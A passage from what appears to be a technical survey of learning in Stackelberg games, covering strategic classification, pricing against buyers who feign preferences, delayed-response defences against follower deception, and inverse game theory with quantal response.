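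Optimal rules are harder to find, because the loss on the data that results from using a rule can have several local minima even when the loss on fixed data is strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that tries out some rules and uses a limit on how much the data can shift as the rule changes to infer how untried rules would perform.

### How speed decides who leads

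In the work described so far, the institution leads because people respond fully to each rule before it changes. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) point out that the order depends on how often each side updates. If an email provider keeps a spam filter for months and spammers rewrite their emails every week, the spammers respond to the filter. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours, the emails that spammers choose each week determine the filter they face for most of that week. The spammers are then in effect the leaders, and they do best to choose emails with the filter's reaction in mind. As an example of people leading, Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

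The institution can choose whether it leads or follows by choosing how fast it updates its decision rule, and it may prefer to follow. In one of their examples, a bank predicts an outcome that equals an applicant's true feature plus noise. True features have mean 0 and variance 1, and all applicants can raise theirs by up to 2.

If the bank leads, applicants add the full 2 at any positive weight. The bank's best weight is then only 1/5, so each applicant gains 0.4 in predicted outcome, and the bank's loss is 0.4 above the unavoidable minimum. If the applicants lead and add m, the bank responds with a weight of 1/(1 + m²). The applicants' gain, m/(1 + m²), is highest at m = 1, where the weight is 1/2, they gain 0.5, and the bank's extra loss falls to 0.25. Both sides do better because applicants add less when the bank would respond to more exaggeration by lowering the feature's weight.

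This result depends on the bank being unable to subtract a constant from every prediction, since doing so would cancel a shift that everyone makes. It also depends on the applicants acting together. A single applicant in a large crowd has almost no effect on the weight, so she would gain by adding 2 while the others added 1.

### Faster learning in 2026

*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) considers a learner who chooses among N rules to classify T applicants. The learner knows which alterations are possible, but sees only the altered features and the true label. The paper proves a bound on Stackelberg regret of order √(T log N), which matches the rate for data that nobody alters. The previous bound, from 2023, grew slightly faster than T^¾. With 1,000 rules and a million applicants, the new bound gives a regret of about 2,600 mistakes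 and the old one about 67,000, ignoring constants.

Both methods sometimes accept everyone. Nobody then has a reason to alter their features, so the learner sees the true ones and can work out how each person would have fared under every rule. However, the learner also accepts every bad risk who arrives in those rounds. Hutton and colleagues noticed that the learner gets the same information whenever it rejects someone, without having to accept bad risks. A rejected person would have altered their features if doing so could have got them accepted, so the features they showed must be their true ones.

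The learner must draw his rule at random and reveal it before the applicant responds. If she knows only the probabilities, his regret can grow in proportion to T. He must also know which alterations are possible; otherwise, his mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules instead of its logarithm. Dong and colleagues' bank does not need to know them, but its guarantee requires a convex loss and has the slower n^¾ rate.

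*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar problem for sellers who set personalised prices. Buyers alter their features to look less willing to pay. A seller who takes the features at face value keeps charging too little, and more data does not help, because buyers keep adapting to the pricing rule. If the seller knows what it costs buyers to alter their features, and estimates the alterations together with demand, regret is of order d√T, where d is the number of features. Researchers in Kenya have tested decision rules that allow for this kind of behaviour in an experiment with real people.

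## 2013–2026: followers who choose so as to mislead the learner

A loan applicant who alters her features wants a better score that day, but a customer who returns every day has another reason to act against her tastes, because what she buys now may affect what she pays later. A follower is myopic if she maximises only her present-round utility, and non-myopic if she also weighs the effect on later rounds. The guarantees so far assume that followers are myopic or that the leader meets a new one every round. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) criticises the methods of Letchford, Blum, Roth, Peng and their colleagues for taking the follower's responses as truthful.

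In the running example, the seller's best price is his unit cost of 1 divided by the degree of homogeneity of the buyer's value function. If the buyer's value is √x and she buys honestly, he settles on a price of 2. If she knows his method and instead buys, at every price, what someone with the value x^0.8 would buy, he settles on 1/0.8, or 1.25, and makes less than half the profit he would have made if she had bought honestly.

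| | She buys honestly | She buys as if v(x) = x^0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2 | 1.25 |
| Units bought per round | 0.0625 | 0.107 |
| Her true utility per round | 0.125 | 0.193 |
| Seller's profit per round | 0.0625 | 0.027 |

The trick works because she seems more sensitive to price than she is. When the price doubles, an honest √x buyer cuts her purchase to a quarter, while an x^0.8 buyer cuts hers to a thirty-second. She loses utility by pretending while the seller experiments. At a price of 2, she buys only 0.01 units and loses 0.044. Once the price has settled at 1.25, she loses only 0.007 a round by pretending, and she is 0.068 a round better off than if she had been honest throughout.

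Merely buying less would not help her. If she acts as though her value were a√x for some a below 1, the degree is still 1/2 and the seller still charges 2, so she just ends up with less of the good.

The seller cannot detect the pretence from his records. The buyer's purchases fit x^0.8 perfectly, and that function meets every assumption of the profit theorem because it is increasing, strongly concave and homogeneous. He could object only if he had reason to expect more curvature. For a buyer who can take at most one unit, the strong-concavity constant σ is 0.16 for x^0.8 and 0.25 for √x.

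### Refusing good prices

The first results on such buyers came from work on online advertising. A website sells the right to show an advertisement to each visitor in a second-price auction with a minimum price. If only one advertiser bids, the minimum becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the same advertiser may receive thousands of these offers a day. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) studied a seller who announces his pricing algorithm to such a buyer and must then keep to it, however she responds.

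Ordinary regret is a poor measure of the seller's performance here. Suppose the advertiser values each visitor at 50 pence but accepts only prices below a penny. An algorithm that soon offers her prices below a penny has low ordinary regret, because she would have rejected any higher price, and one that does so sooner has even lower regret. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed therefore compare the seller with one who charges the best fixed price to a truthful buyer. This is Stackelberg regret again, because a buyer who faces the same price for ever has no reason to lie.

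They also assume that the buyer discounts the future, so a gain in the next round is worth only γ times as much to her as the same gain now. An advertiser, for instance, may want to reach people soon after they have looked at her products, or before a film opens. The buyer's horizon, T_γ, is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is close to 1/(1 − γ) when there are many rounds. With γ = 0.9, all the rounds together matter to her about as much as ten undiscounted rounds.

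Their simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. Suppose the price starts at 1 pound and falls by 1% each time, and the buyer values the good at 50 pence. A myopic buyer refuses 69 times and then accepts. A buyer with γ = 0.9 refuses 78 times, because each extra refusal makes every later purchase 1% cheaper, and accepts at about 46 pence. With 10,000 rounds, a buyer who does not discount refuses about 520 times and then pays about half a penny in each remaining round.

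If the seller cuts the price by about 1/√T after each refusal, where T is the number of rounds, the regret is at most of order T_γ√T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that no algorithm in a broad family that includes this one can guarantee regret of lower order than √T. It also gives an algorithm outside that family that deters the buyer from refusing prices below her value. The regret of this algorithm is within a factor of order log T of the lower bound for all algorithms.

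If the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller has to estimate how often she would accept each price. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed have him work in phases, each of which begins with him trying every price on a short list for many rounds. He then charges the price that earned the most and ignores her responses for the rest of the phase, so she has no reason to lie during that time. To change the result by lying during the trials, she would have to turn down good offers repeatedly. The seller therefore makes the trials longer than a good estimate requires, so that lying costs her more than she can gain.

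Whatever algorithm the seller chooses, his regret against some buyer is at least T_γ/12. If that buyer does not discount the future, T_γ equals T, so the seller loses a fixed share of the possible revenue however long he learns.

### Posing as another type

A leader who knows which types of follower he might face can make some disguises unattractive. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a ranger chooses one of two conservation areas to patrol and a poacher chooses one to raid. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the ranger considers both equally likely. Each cell below lists the payoffs of the ranger, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order.

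| | Poacher raids area 1 | Poacher raids area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrols area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Ranger patrols area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

If the ranger knew he faced type A, he would patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, and she would average zero from raiding either area. If she broke the tie in his favour by raiding area 1, he would get 1/2. If he knew he faced type B, he would divide his time equally between the areas, she would again raid area 1, and he would get 0. His average over the two types would be 1/4.

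The ranger can tell honest poachers apart by patrolling area 1 three fifths of the time, since type A then raids area 1 and type B raids area 2. But type A does better by responding as type B would. The ranger then divides his time equally, and when type A raids area 1 she gets −1 half the time and 3 the other half. Her average payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the ranger's falls to 0 whichever type he faces. Type B gains nothing from posing as type A.

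The ranger can fix this by changing what a type B poacher does. When he believes he faces type B, he patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that type B prefers area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass as type B must now raid area 2 as well, which gives her −1/3, so she would rather be honest and get 0. The ranger loses 0.005 whenever he faces type B, but his overall average is 0.2475, almost what he would get if nobody lied. If he used one patrol plan against both types, he could get at most 0.

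Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it. If followers were honest, the leader could solve for each type separately in polynomial time. The problem becomes tractable again if the leader may randomise over plans for each type and considers only policies under which no follower gains by lying.

A follower's deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If the follower convincingly acts as though she enjoys mutual cooperation, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1.

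### How much a follower can take

The ranger's policy depends on a short list of possible types. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) instead let the follower feign any payoffs. They ask which outcomes she can bring about if the leader learns the feigned payoffs and picks his best strategy against them.

The follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least his maximin value, the most he can guarantee himself whatever she does. If it gave him less, he would choose his maximin strategy instead. Otherwise, she can steer him to it by answering every other strategy with the action that hurts him most. Those responses might not fit any payoffs, and a careful leader could then detect the deception. But Birmpas and colleagues prove that she can always find payoffs that lead to the same outcome, and compute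 them in polynomial time.

A small game based on one of theirs shows how large the effect can be. The leader chooses Top or Bottom, and the follower chooses Left or Right. The leader gets 1 if they play Top and Left, and 0 otherwise. Left pays the follower 1 if the leader plays Bottom and 0 if he plays Top, while Right always pays her 0.1. If he plays Top with probability q, she expects 1 − q from Left, so she plays Left as long as q is at most 0.9. He therefore plays Top 90% of the time, which gives him 0.9 and her 0.1. If she instead acts as though Right paid her 0.99, she plays Left only if q is at most 0.01, so he plays Top 1% of the time. She then gets 0.99 and he gets 0.01, which is barely above his maximin value of 0, the payoff he would get if she always played Right.

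The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, but the buyer in the running example has similar power. She can do better by feigning 1.083x^0.8 instead of x^0.8. The seller still charges 1.25, and she now buys 0.16 units, exactly what she truly wants at that price, for a utility of 0.2. With a feigned degree of 0.9 and a suitable scale, the price falls to 1.11 and her utility rises to 0.225. As the degree approaches 1, the price approaches the seller's cost of 1, and she gets nearly all of the 0.25 that their trade can create. However, each of these functions is closer to a straight line than the last, so if the seller can justify a lower limit on curvature, he also limits how far she can push the price down.

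### Waiting before using a response

A follower gains from lying only if the leader acts on the lie while the follower still cares about the result. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* therefore has the leader commit to waiting D rounds before using each response.

Suppose the follower's utility in each round is between 0 and 1. A lie today changes nothing until D rounds from now. From then on it can raise her utility by at most 1 per round, and she values those gains today at no more than

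γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

She will therefore never give up more than this amount in any round to mislead him. With γ = 0.9, the leader can keep her sacrifice below 0.01 by setting D to at least 66, so that 0.9^D is at most 0.001. A more patient follower requires a longer delay. With γ = 0.99, D must be at least 917.

In the running example, a delay of 66 rounds makes it unprofitable for the buyer to imitate an x^0.8 buyer at a price of 2, where doing so lowers her utility by 0.044. It does not rule out imitation at a price of 1.25, where she loses only 0.007. Each extra round of delay multiplies the largest loss she would accept by 0.9, so a delay of 130 rounds reduces that limit to about 0.00001. If she can buy at most one unit, strong concavity then guarantees that her purchase is within 0.01 units of the amount she truly wants.

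The method of Roth and colleagues tolerates small errors in the buyer's choices, whatever their pattern, so the seller could combine it with a delay. But LearnPrice needs each purchase to set the next price, so a delay of 130 rounds makes an already long search about 130 times longer.

The leader must also be able to keep his promise, and the follower must believe that he will. A seller who sees today's sales may be tempted to act on them tomorrow. The 2022 paper describes a hypothetical third party that stands between leader and follower and releases the data after a delay.

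### Learning from slightly wrong responses

Because of the delay, every response from a non-myopic follower is close to her best response. The designer must still find a learning method that tolerates these small deviations, and how difficult that is depends on the game.

In the bank's problem, an applicant's small errors in choosing her features do little harm. If her cost of altering them is strongly convex, any nearly optimal choice must be close to the optimal one, so the bank's loss hardly changes. In a security game, however, an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may attack either, and the defender's payoff may be very different at each. The attacker's response is reliable only if the defender's strategy is away from the boundaries between best-response regions.

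The leader also has to choose strategies during the delay. The simplest solution is to run D copies of the learning method in rotation. With a delay of 66, the first copy handles rounds 1, 67, 133 and so on, so it uses only responses that are at least 66 rounds old. The total regret is then at most D times that of one copy. In several games the leader can do better by experimenting once and then using the best strategy found so far until the response becomes available.

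For example, a seller facing a buyer with a fixed value can search by halving. If he knows her value is between 0 and 1, he offers a price of 1/2 and chooses a delay long enough that she would not give up more than 1/4 to mislead him. If she buys, her value is at least 1/4, and if she refuses, it is at most 3/4, so either answer rules out a quarter of the range. While he waits, he charges a price she is certain to accept. In the next step he narrows the range and lengthens the delay.

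The table gives the paper's regret bounds, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column uses a million rounds, a horizon T_γ of 10, ten targets and ten features.

| Setting | Order of Stackelberg regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security game with n targets | n(log T + T_γ) | 240 |
| Selling one item, fixed value | log T + T_γ log T_γ | 37 |
| Selling one item, value varies randomly | √T + T_γ | 1,010 |
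| Classification with d features | T_γ^¼ × √d × T^¾ | 178,000 |
| Any finite game with m + 1 leader actions | T_γ(√m/V + m³T_γ) | depends on V |

In the last row, V is the volume of a ball that fits inside the best-response region containing the leader's best strategy. V can be tiny, so the bound for general games is often useless. In the other rows, the follower's patience raises the bound surprisingly little. For classification, the bound for a horizon of ten rounds is 78% higher than the bound for myopic applicants. A bank rarely scores the same applicant thousands of times, but the paper's example of a repeat follower is a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam.

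All these bounds require the leader to know γ. If he doesn't know it in a security or pricing game, he can run several copies of the algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each copy produces a range for the best strategy, and the ranges from copies with long enough delays must overlap. The leader starts with the longest delay, adds shorter ones for as long as all the ranges still overlap, and chooses a strategy from the overlap. In security games, the regret then grows like n × T_γ × log T instead of n(log T + T_γ), and the paper leaves open whether this difference is necessary.

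Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, extend the use of delays to an employer who knows much less. The worker's type changes at random from round to round, and she may lie when she reports it to him. He can't see what she does or how much she gains, and he doesn't know her discount factor or even his own payoff function. A delay makes lying unprofitable in most cases, so he can use her reports to estimate her preferences for each type by a kind of repeated halving. His regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

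### One problem instead of n

The need to tolerate wrong responses also led to a faster method for security games against myopic attackers. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, the defender solves a single problem instead of learning a separate region for each of n targets, as in the n³ method of Peng and colleagues.

A defender's strategy is conservative if it wastes no protection on targets that the attacker would not choose. The paper proves that exactly one conservative strategy is best for the defender, and that this strategy also minimises the attacker's highest possible payoff. The defender can therefore look for it by minimising that payoff.

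He learns something about the best strategy from each attack. Suppose he guards a target with probability 0.5 and she attacks it. If the best strategy guarded that target less than half the time, she could gain more there than she is gaining now, which is impossible because the best strategy minimises her gain. So the best strategy guards this target at least half the time.

In the two-target game of Blum and colleagues, the second target is worth twice as much to the attacker as the first. If the guard divides his time equally, she attacks the second target, so it needs at least half his time. He then guards it three quarters of the time, and she attacks the first target, which therefore needs at least a quarter. The second target's share must be between 1/2 and 3/4, and the correct share is 2/3.

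With more targets, the defender tries the centre of the region that remains, and each attack removes a fixed share of its volume or settles a target's protection. He needs about n queries for an approximately best strategy, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about n² for an exact one. If the attacker's responses are slightly wrong, the defender reduces each lower limit a little and the method still works.

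### Two-item menus

A seller who posts a single price loses the sale whenever the buyer refuses. Even against a myopic buyer with a fixed value, this makes his regret grow like log log T. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes this term by having the seller offer two versions of the item, one of them slightly worse, such as a smaller quantity, a lower level of service or a chance of getting the item. The menu helps here mainly because the seller makes a sale whichever version the buyer chooses, though menus can also reveal more about a myopic buyer than a single price does.

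Suppose the seller knows that her value is between 0.4 and 0.6. He offers her 80% of the item for 0.32 or all of it for 0.42. A buyer with a value of 0.55 gains 0.12 from the smaller version and 0.13 from the whole item, so she takes the whole. A buyer with a value of 0.45 gains 0.04 and 0.03, so she takes the smaller one. In general, if the range starts at a and has width δ, the seller offers

- a share 1 − δ of the item for (1 − δ)a, or
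- the whole item for a + δ²/2.

The whole item is then better for her than the smaller version by δ times the difference between her value and the middle of the range. As the range narrows, the smaller version becomes nearly the whole item, and the seller's loss per round shrinks in proportion to δ. If he offered only a single price in the middle of the range, he would lose a whole sale when she refused, however narrow the range was.

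A patient buyer might choose the wrong version to get better terms later. Zuo's seller therefore offers the same menu for a whole phase. If she switches between the two versions during a phase, he stops selling to her for good, so to mislead him she has to take the wrong version in every round. The phases get longer as the range narrows, because she then loses less from each wrong choice. Near the middle of the range she may still choose wrongly and lose almost nothing, so he keeps a margin and discards only three eighths of the range.

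The loss per round falls by a fixed factor from one phase to the next, while phase length grows much more slowly, so the total regret is at most a constant times T_γ, however many rounds there are. Zuo proves that no menu can achieve a better order. The previous best bounds for single prices were of order log T + T_γ log T_γ and T_γ log T_γ log log T.

The gain is smaller in practice than it looks, because log log T is only about 3 for a billion rounds. The threat is also harsh, since a buyer who clicks on the wrong version once by mistake could never buy again. The method also assumes that the buyer's value never changes and that the seller knows γ.

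Zuo also compares learning from choices with asking the buyer for her value at the start. The seller would promise a schedule of offers for each answer, designed so that the buyer does best by answering truthfully and never wants to leave early. For any pricing algorithm that learns from her choices, there is a schedule of this kind that earns at least as much from every buyer, and for every such schedule there is an algorithm that does at least as well using choices alone. When the buyer plans ahead, the lowest achievable regret is therefore the same whether the seller learns from her choices or asks for her value.

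### Workers who hide what they can do

Followers may also mislead a leader about which actions they can take. For example, a software developer may hide a fast way of working while she and her client agree on a project's scope. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study an employer who infers a worker's options from her past actions, assumes she has no others, and offers the contract that would be best for him if he were right.

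If an employer cannot check a worker's costs, she can take the whole surplus. Suppose she can do a job worth 1 to him at a cost of 0.4, but behaves as though it cost her 1 and refuses any lower pay. He believes her, so he expects to make nothing whether or not he hires her. If he hires her at a pay of 1, she keeps the full surplus of 0.6. She could make him strictly prefer to hire her by behaving as though her cost were slightly below 1.

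If the employer can check the worker's costs, perhaps by watching how long she works, she can exaggerate the job's difficulty only by actually wasting effort. She can still gain by hiding her abilities. Suppose she can succeed every time without effort, and success is worth 1 to him. If he knew this, he would pay her nothing. Instead, she shows him only three options: doing nothing, succeeding half the time with no effort, and succeeding every time with effort that costs her 1/4. To get the full effort, he has to pay her 1/2 for each success, since she would prefer the easy option for any less. He then keeps 1/2, the same as he would get by paying nothing and letting her succeed half the time. If he chooses to pay, she gains 1/4 after the cost of her effort, whereas an honest worker would have gained nothing.

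She can do better by showing a carefully chosen range of options. Deng and Li prove that she can always get at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the largest possible surplus. The employer's share can be arbitrarily small, but he is guaranteed a share of order 1/log L if, leaving aside doing nothing, the most productive of her real options is worth at most L times as much to him as the least productive. He never gains from her concealment, though the total surplus can rise or fall. In the example it falls because she spends effort that produces nothing.

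The model describes the end of a long relationship, when the employer has formed firm beliefs and the worker has pretended throughout. It leaves out what she loses along the way by pretending, and the delays and repeated menus rely on those losses.

### Followers who do not discount

Delays stop working as γ approaches 1, because the limit γ^D/(1 − γ) then shrinks very slowly as D grows. A follower who does not discount can wait out any delay that is short compared with the whole relationship.

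Zuo gives a short argument for why no cleverer scheme can help a seller. Suppose the buyer values an item at either 0.5 or 1. Let T_γ be the total number of rounds, with later rounds weighted by the discount, and let A be the weighted number in which a low-value buyer would get the item. The seller loses at least 0.5 for each weighted round in which the low-value buyer doesn't get it, or 0.5(T_γ − A) in total. A high-value buyer could gain at least 0.5A by imitating the low-value buyer, who never pays more in total than the items are worth to her. To prevent this, the seller must let the high-value buyer keep at least that much. Raising A therefore increases his minimum loss on the high-value buyer and reduces it on the low-value one. In the best case for him, A is half of T_γ and he still loses T_γ/4 on either buyer. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 2.5 over all rounds, and without discounting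 it averages 0.25 per round.

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed point out that the seller can still quickly learn what the buyer will pay if he draws his prices at random and ignores her responses, because she then has no reason to lie. But he cannot use this knowledge to set later prices, because if she expects him to do so, she has a reason to lie from the beginning. Zuo cites a standard result in economics that when buyer and seller discount the future equally, the seller does best to pick one price, based on what he believed about buyers before he met her, and never change it.

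In other games, a leader can do better than a single fixed strategy even if the follower does not discount future payoffs. The ranger's policy raises his average payoff from 0 to 0.2475 against poachers who are willing to imitate another type indefinitely, because he can lower the payoff from behaving like a type B poacher. However, he needs to know the possible types in advance, and a seller who knows only that his customer's utility is concave does not have this information.

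A seller with many regular customers can also avoid the problem by setting each customer's prices from everyone else's purchases. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed note that buyers have no reason to lie if a new one arrives each round and prices depend only on earlier buyers. Similarly, a regular customer whose purchases don't affect her own prices cannot lower them by pretending, however patient she is, unless she conspires with others. But the seller can no longer tailor prices to her own preferences, and he has to learn from a varied population, which makes near-optimal profit much harder to guarantee.

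## 2022–2026: when best responses say too little

Even a follower with no reason to mislead the leader may reveal little about her preferences. A shopper who can buy any quantity reveals her marginal value for each good, because it equals the good's price at the bundle she chooses, but a follower choosing from a short list of actions reveals only which one is best for her, not by how much.

In the small game from 2009, the follower switches from B to A when the leader plays U half the time. The leader can infer that A's advantage over B when he plays U is as large as B's advantage over A when he plays D, but he cannot tell whether that advantage is 1 or 100. He also cannot tell whether she would rather he played U or D, because adding 5 to both of her payoffs in the U row changes none of her choices. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, show that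 adding a constant to her payoffs in a row never changes the leader's best strategy either, so he doesn't need to know which row she prefers unless he cares how well off she is.

Actions that the follower never takes leave a more serious gap. The table below adapts an example from Wu and colleagues. Each cell lists the payoffs of the leader, a nearly indifferent follower and a decided follower, in that order.

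| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 100, 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Leader plays D | −99, 0.9, 0 | 1.1, 1, 1 |

Both followers prefer B however the leader mixes U and D, so he can't tell them apart from any number of best responses. If neither ever makes a mistake, he doesn't need to, and he should play D. But a nearly indifferent follower may well choose A by mistake, and if the leader has played D, he then loses 99.

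### Learning from mistakes

Wu and colleagues assume that followers do make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the quantal response model, a follower who expects utility uⱼ from action j chooses it with a probability proportional to

e^(λuⱼ),

where λ measures how carefully she chooses. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she approaches a perfect best response. Buyers followed the same formula when Roth, Slivkins and colleagues had the seller add random noise to his prices. Here the noise is in the follower's own perception of her payoffs.

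Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

ln(Pⱼ/Pₖ) = λ(uⱼ − uₖ).

The leader can therefore measure how much more the follower values one action than another by counting how often she chooses each. Suppose λ is 1 and the follower chooses coffee 73% of the time and tea 27%. The ratio is about 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1, so coffee is worth about 1 more to her than tea. If she chose each half the time, they would be worth the same to her.

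Wu and colleagues cite experiments with people that put λ at 7.6 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. At that value, the nearly indifferent follower in the table plays A 32% of the time, and the decided follower plays it about once in 2,000 rounds. After a few dozen rounds, the leader can be fairly sure which one he faces. Against the nearly indifferent follower, U earns him about 32 a round and D loses him about 31, so he should play U. Against the decided follower, D is still slightly better, earning 1.05 a round to U's 0.95.

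If the leader could see the follower's exact choice probabilities, he would need to try only as many strategies as he has actions. He would play each action in turn, and her probabilities would give him all her payoff differences in that row. With 20 leader actions and 22 follower actions, he would need 20 strategies. In a game of that size with a follower who always best-responds, the leader in Peng and colleagues' work might have to check 184,756 corners.

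In practice he sees one choice at a time and has to estimate the probabilities. Let m and n be the numbers of leader and follower actions, and let ρ be the lowest probability with which she plays any action while he is learning. Wu and colleagues prove that he needs on the order of

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

responses to bring his average error in her payoffs down to ε/λ with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving aside the constants that don't affect her choices. With ten actions on each side, ρ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 150,000 responses, ignoring constants.

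The advantage disappears as followers become more careful, because ρ shrinks. If λ doubled to 15.2, the decided follower would play A about once in four million rounds. When nearly all responses to one leader action are the same, Wu and colleagues suggest that the leader mix that action equally with a random strategy, which may bring the follower's payoffs closer together. This fails in the table above, because A is worse than B by the same amount under every mixture.

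They tested the method only on randomly generated games because the real records, which come from security work, are confidential. In games with ten actions on each side, the leader learned more by repeating ten strategies many times than by spreading the same number of rounds over 100 or more strategies.

The estimates can also help a leader whose follower will later choose perfectly, provided he avoids strategies that leave her indifferent. In the small game from 2009, his best strategy is to play U half the time, which makes her indifferent between A and B. If his estimates of her payoffs are slightly wrong, she may choose A, and his payoff drops from 3.5 to 1.5. Wu and colleagues have him move a little towards a strategy at which B is clearly her best response. If the errors in his estimates add up to at most 0.01, he moves 3% of the way, plays U with probability 0.485 and gets 3.485.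 The method works only if he can make each of her actions her best response by a clear margin, which is impossible for an action like A in the table.

### Separating stakes from carefulness

In the formula, λ and the utilities appear only as a product, so a follower with λ = 1 and a utility difference of 1 chooses exactly like one with λ = 2 and a difference of 1/2. A leader who sees a 73–27 split cannot tell whether it comes from a follower with a stronger preference or one who chooses more carefully. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming λ is known.

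The product is enough to predict how the same follower will respond to other strategies, as long as she stays equally careful, but not to work out what her choices are worth to her or how she would behave if she took more care.

If utility is quasi-linear, a seller can separate λ from the utility difference because he knows the size of a price change in pounds. Suppose coffee and tea cost the same and 73% of purchases are coffee. He raises the price of coffee by 10 pence, and the split becomes even. The 0.10-pound increase has lowered the logarithm of the ratio of coffee to tea purchases from about 1 to 0, so λ is about 10 per pound, and coffee was worth 10 pence more than tea. But this calculation depends on the model. If buyers' mistakes follow some other pattern, the same split may correspond to a different utility difference.

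### Choosing actions that reveal more

In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) have the leader choose his actions to learn from the follower's responses. They also assume quantal response with a known λ, but both players choose from continuous ranges, and the leader knows the form of the follower's cost function, though not its parameters.

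The contract problem shows why the choice of action matters. Suppose an employer pays a worker u per unit, and producing x units costs her θx²/2. Under quantal response with λ = 1, her output varies around u/θ with a standard deviation of 1/√θ, which doesn't depend on u. The employer wants to know whether θ is 20 or 25. At a rate of 10, she produces an average of 0.5 units if θ is 20 and 0.4 if it is 25, and the difference is hard to see because the standard deviation is about 0.2. At a rate of 100, the averages are 5 and 4, so one day's output is nearly always enough to tell which θ is correct.

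Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible responses change with the unknown parameters. In each round, Chen and colleagues have the leader take the action with the most Fisher information at the current estimate, then update the estimate to the parameters that make all the responses so far most likely. They prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters, provided different parameters always produce different response probabilities.

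Informative actions can be expensive, as a rate of 100 would be for the employer. In another version, the leader subtracts a bonus for information from each action's estimated cost and picks the action with the lowest result. The bonus shrinks to zero over time.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on one simulated game with three unknown parameters. In 50 runs of 20 rounds, the leader's estimates varied less when he sought information than when he chose actions at random. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, they compared the leader who received the bonus with one who always took the action that currently looked best. The bonus brought him closer to the true best action in the early rounds, but later the two did about equally well. Planning experiments therefore helps a leader most when he has only a few rounds, but Chen and colleagues have no theorem about how much it helps in a limited time.

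### Options that no contract can isolate

A leader can also be unable to test some actions. In *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) study an employer who offers workers a share of the reward they produce. The jobs change from round to round. The employer knows what each job would bring in, but its cost to the worker depends on hidden numbers, such as the value of her time, that stay the same throughout. Workers always choose the job that pays them most after costs.

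Suppose the usual job brings in 0.50 and costs the worker 0.25, and the employer knows both figures. A new job would bring in 0.51 at an unknown cost. If he offers her a share s of the reward, switching to the new job raises her pay by only 0.01s, so she switches only if the new job costs her at most 0.01s more than the usual one. Even if he gave her the whole reward, he would learn only whether the new job costs her more than 0.26. If the usual job did not exist, he could test any cost up to 0.51, just as a seller can test any price.

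Feng and colleagues call an action degenerate if no contract can make it the worker's best response. Here the new job is degenerate if it costs more than 0.26. This would do no harm in a single round, since the employer doesn't need to know the cost of a job he can't get the worker to do, but a sequence of jobs that keeps him in doubt does harm him.

Normally he offers a 50% share, she does the usual job, and he keeps 0.25. Suppose the new job costs her at least 0.25507. If it costs exactly that, he could offer 50.7%, get the new job done and keep about 0.0014 more. To find out whether it costs less than 0.256, he has to offer 60%. If it costs more, she does the usual job and he keeps only 0.20. He has then ruled out a small part of the range of possible values of her time. The next new job takes slightly fewer hours, so its lowest possible cost is again 0.25507, and he faces the same decision.

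If the value of her time could be anywhere from some figure to twice that figure, he loses at least about 9 in total by ruling out the whole range, whichever shares he offers. If he never tests, he may be losing 0.0014 a round, which adds up to 9 after about 6,400 rounds.

Feng and colleagues prove that with three actions and two features per job, no method can keep Stackelberg regret below T^¼/32 over T rounds. They do this by making the new job's advantage smaller when T is larger. With a single job to accept or refuse, regret can grow as slowly as log log T. The difference is very large in theory but takes a long time to appear, since T^¼/32 is still only about 1 after a million rounds.

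With d features, regret must grow at least as fast as T^(1/2 − 1/(2d)), and the algorithm guarantees that it grows no faster than T^(1 − 1/(2d+1)), ignoring factors that depend on d. For two features the exponents are 1/4 and 4/5, so the best achievable rate could be much lower than the guaranteed one.

The employer can avoid the problem by setting a separate payment for each job. If he pays nothing for the usual job, the worker takes the new one whenever its payment covers its cost, so the employer can test any cost he likes. Feng and colleagues show that regret again grows only like log log T. The nearly equal jobs therefore cause harm only because one shared percentage has to reward both.

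### Unknown types of follower

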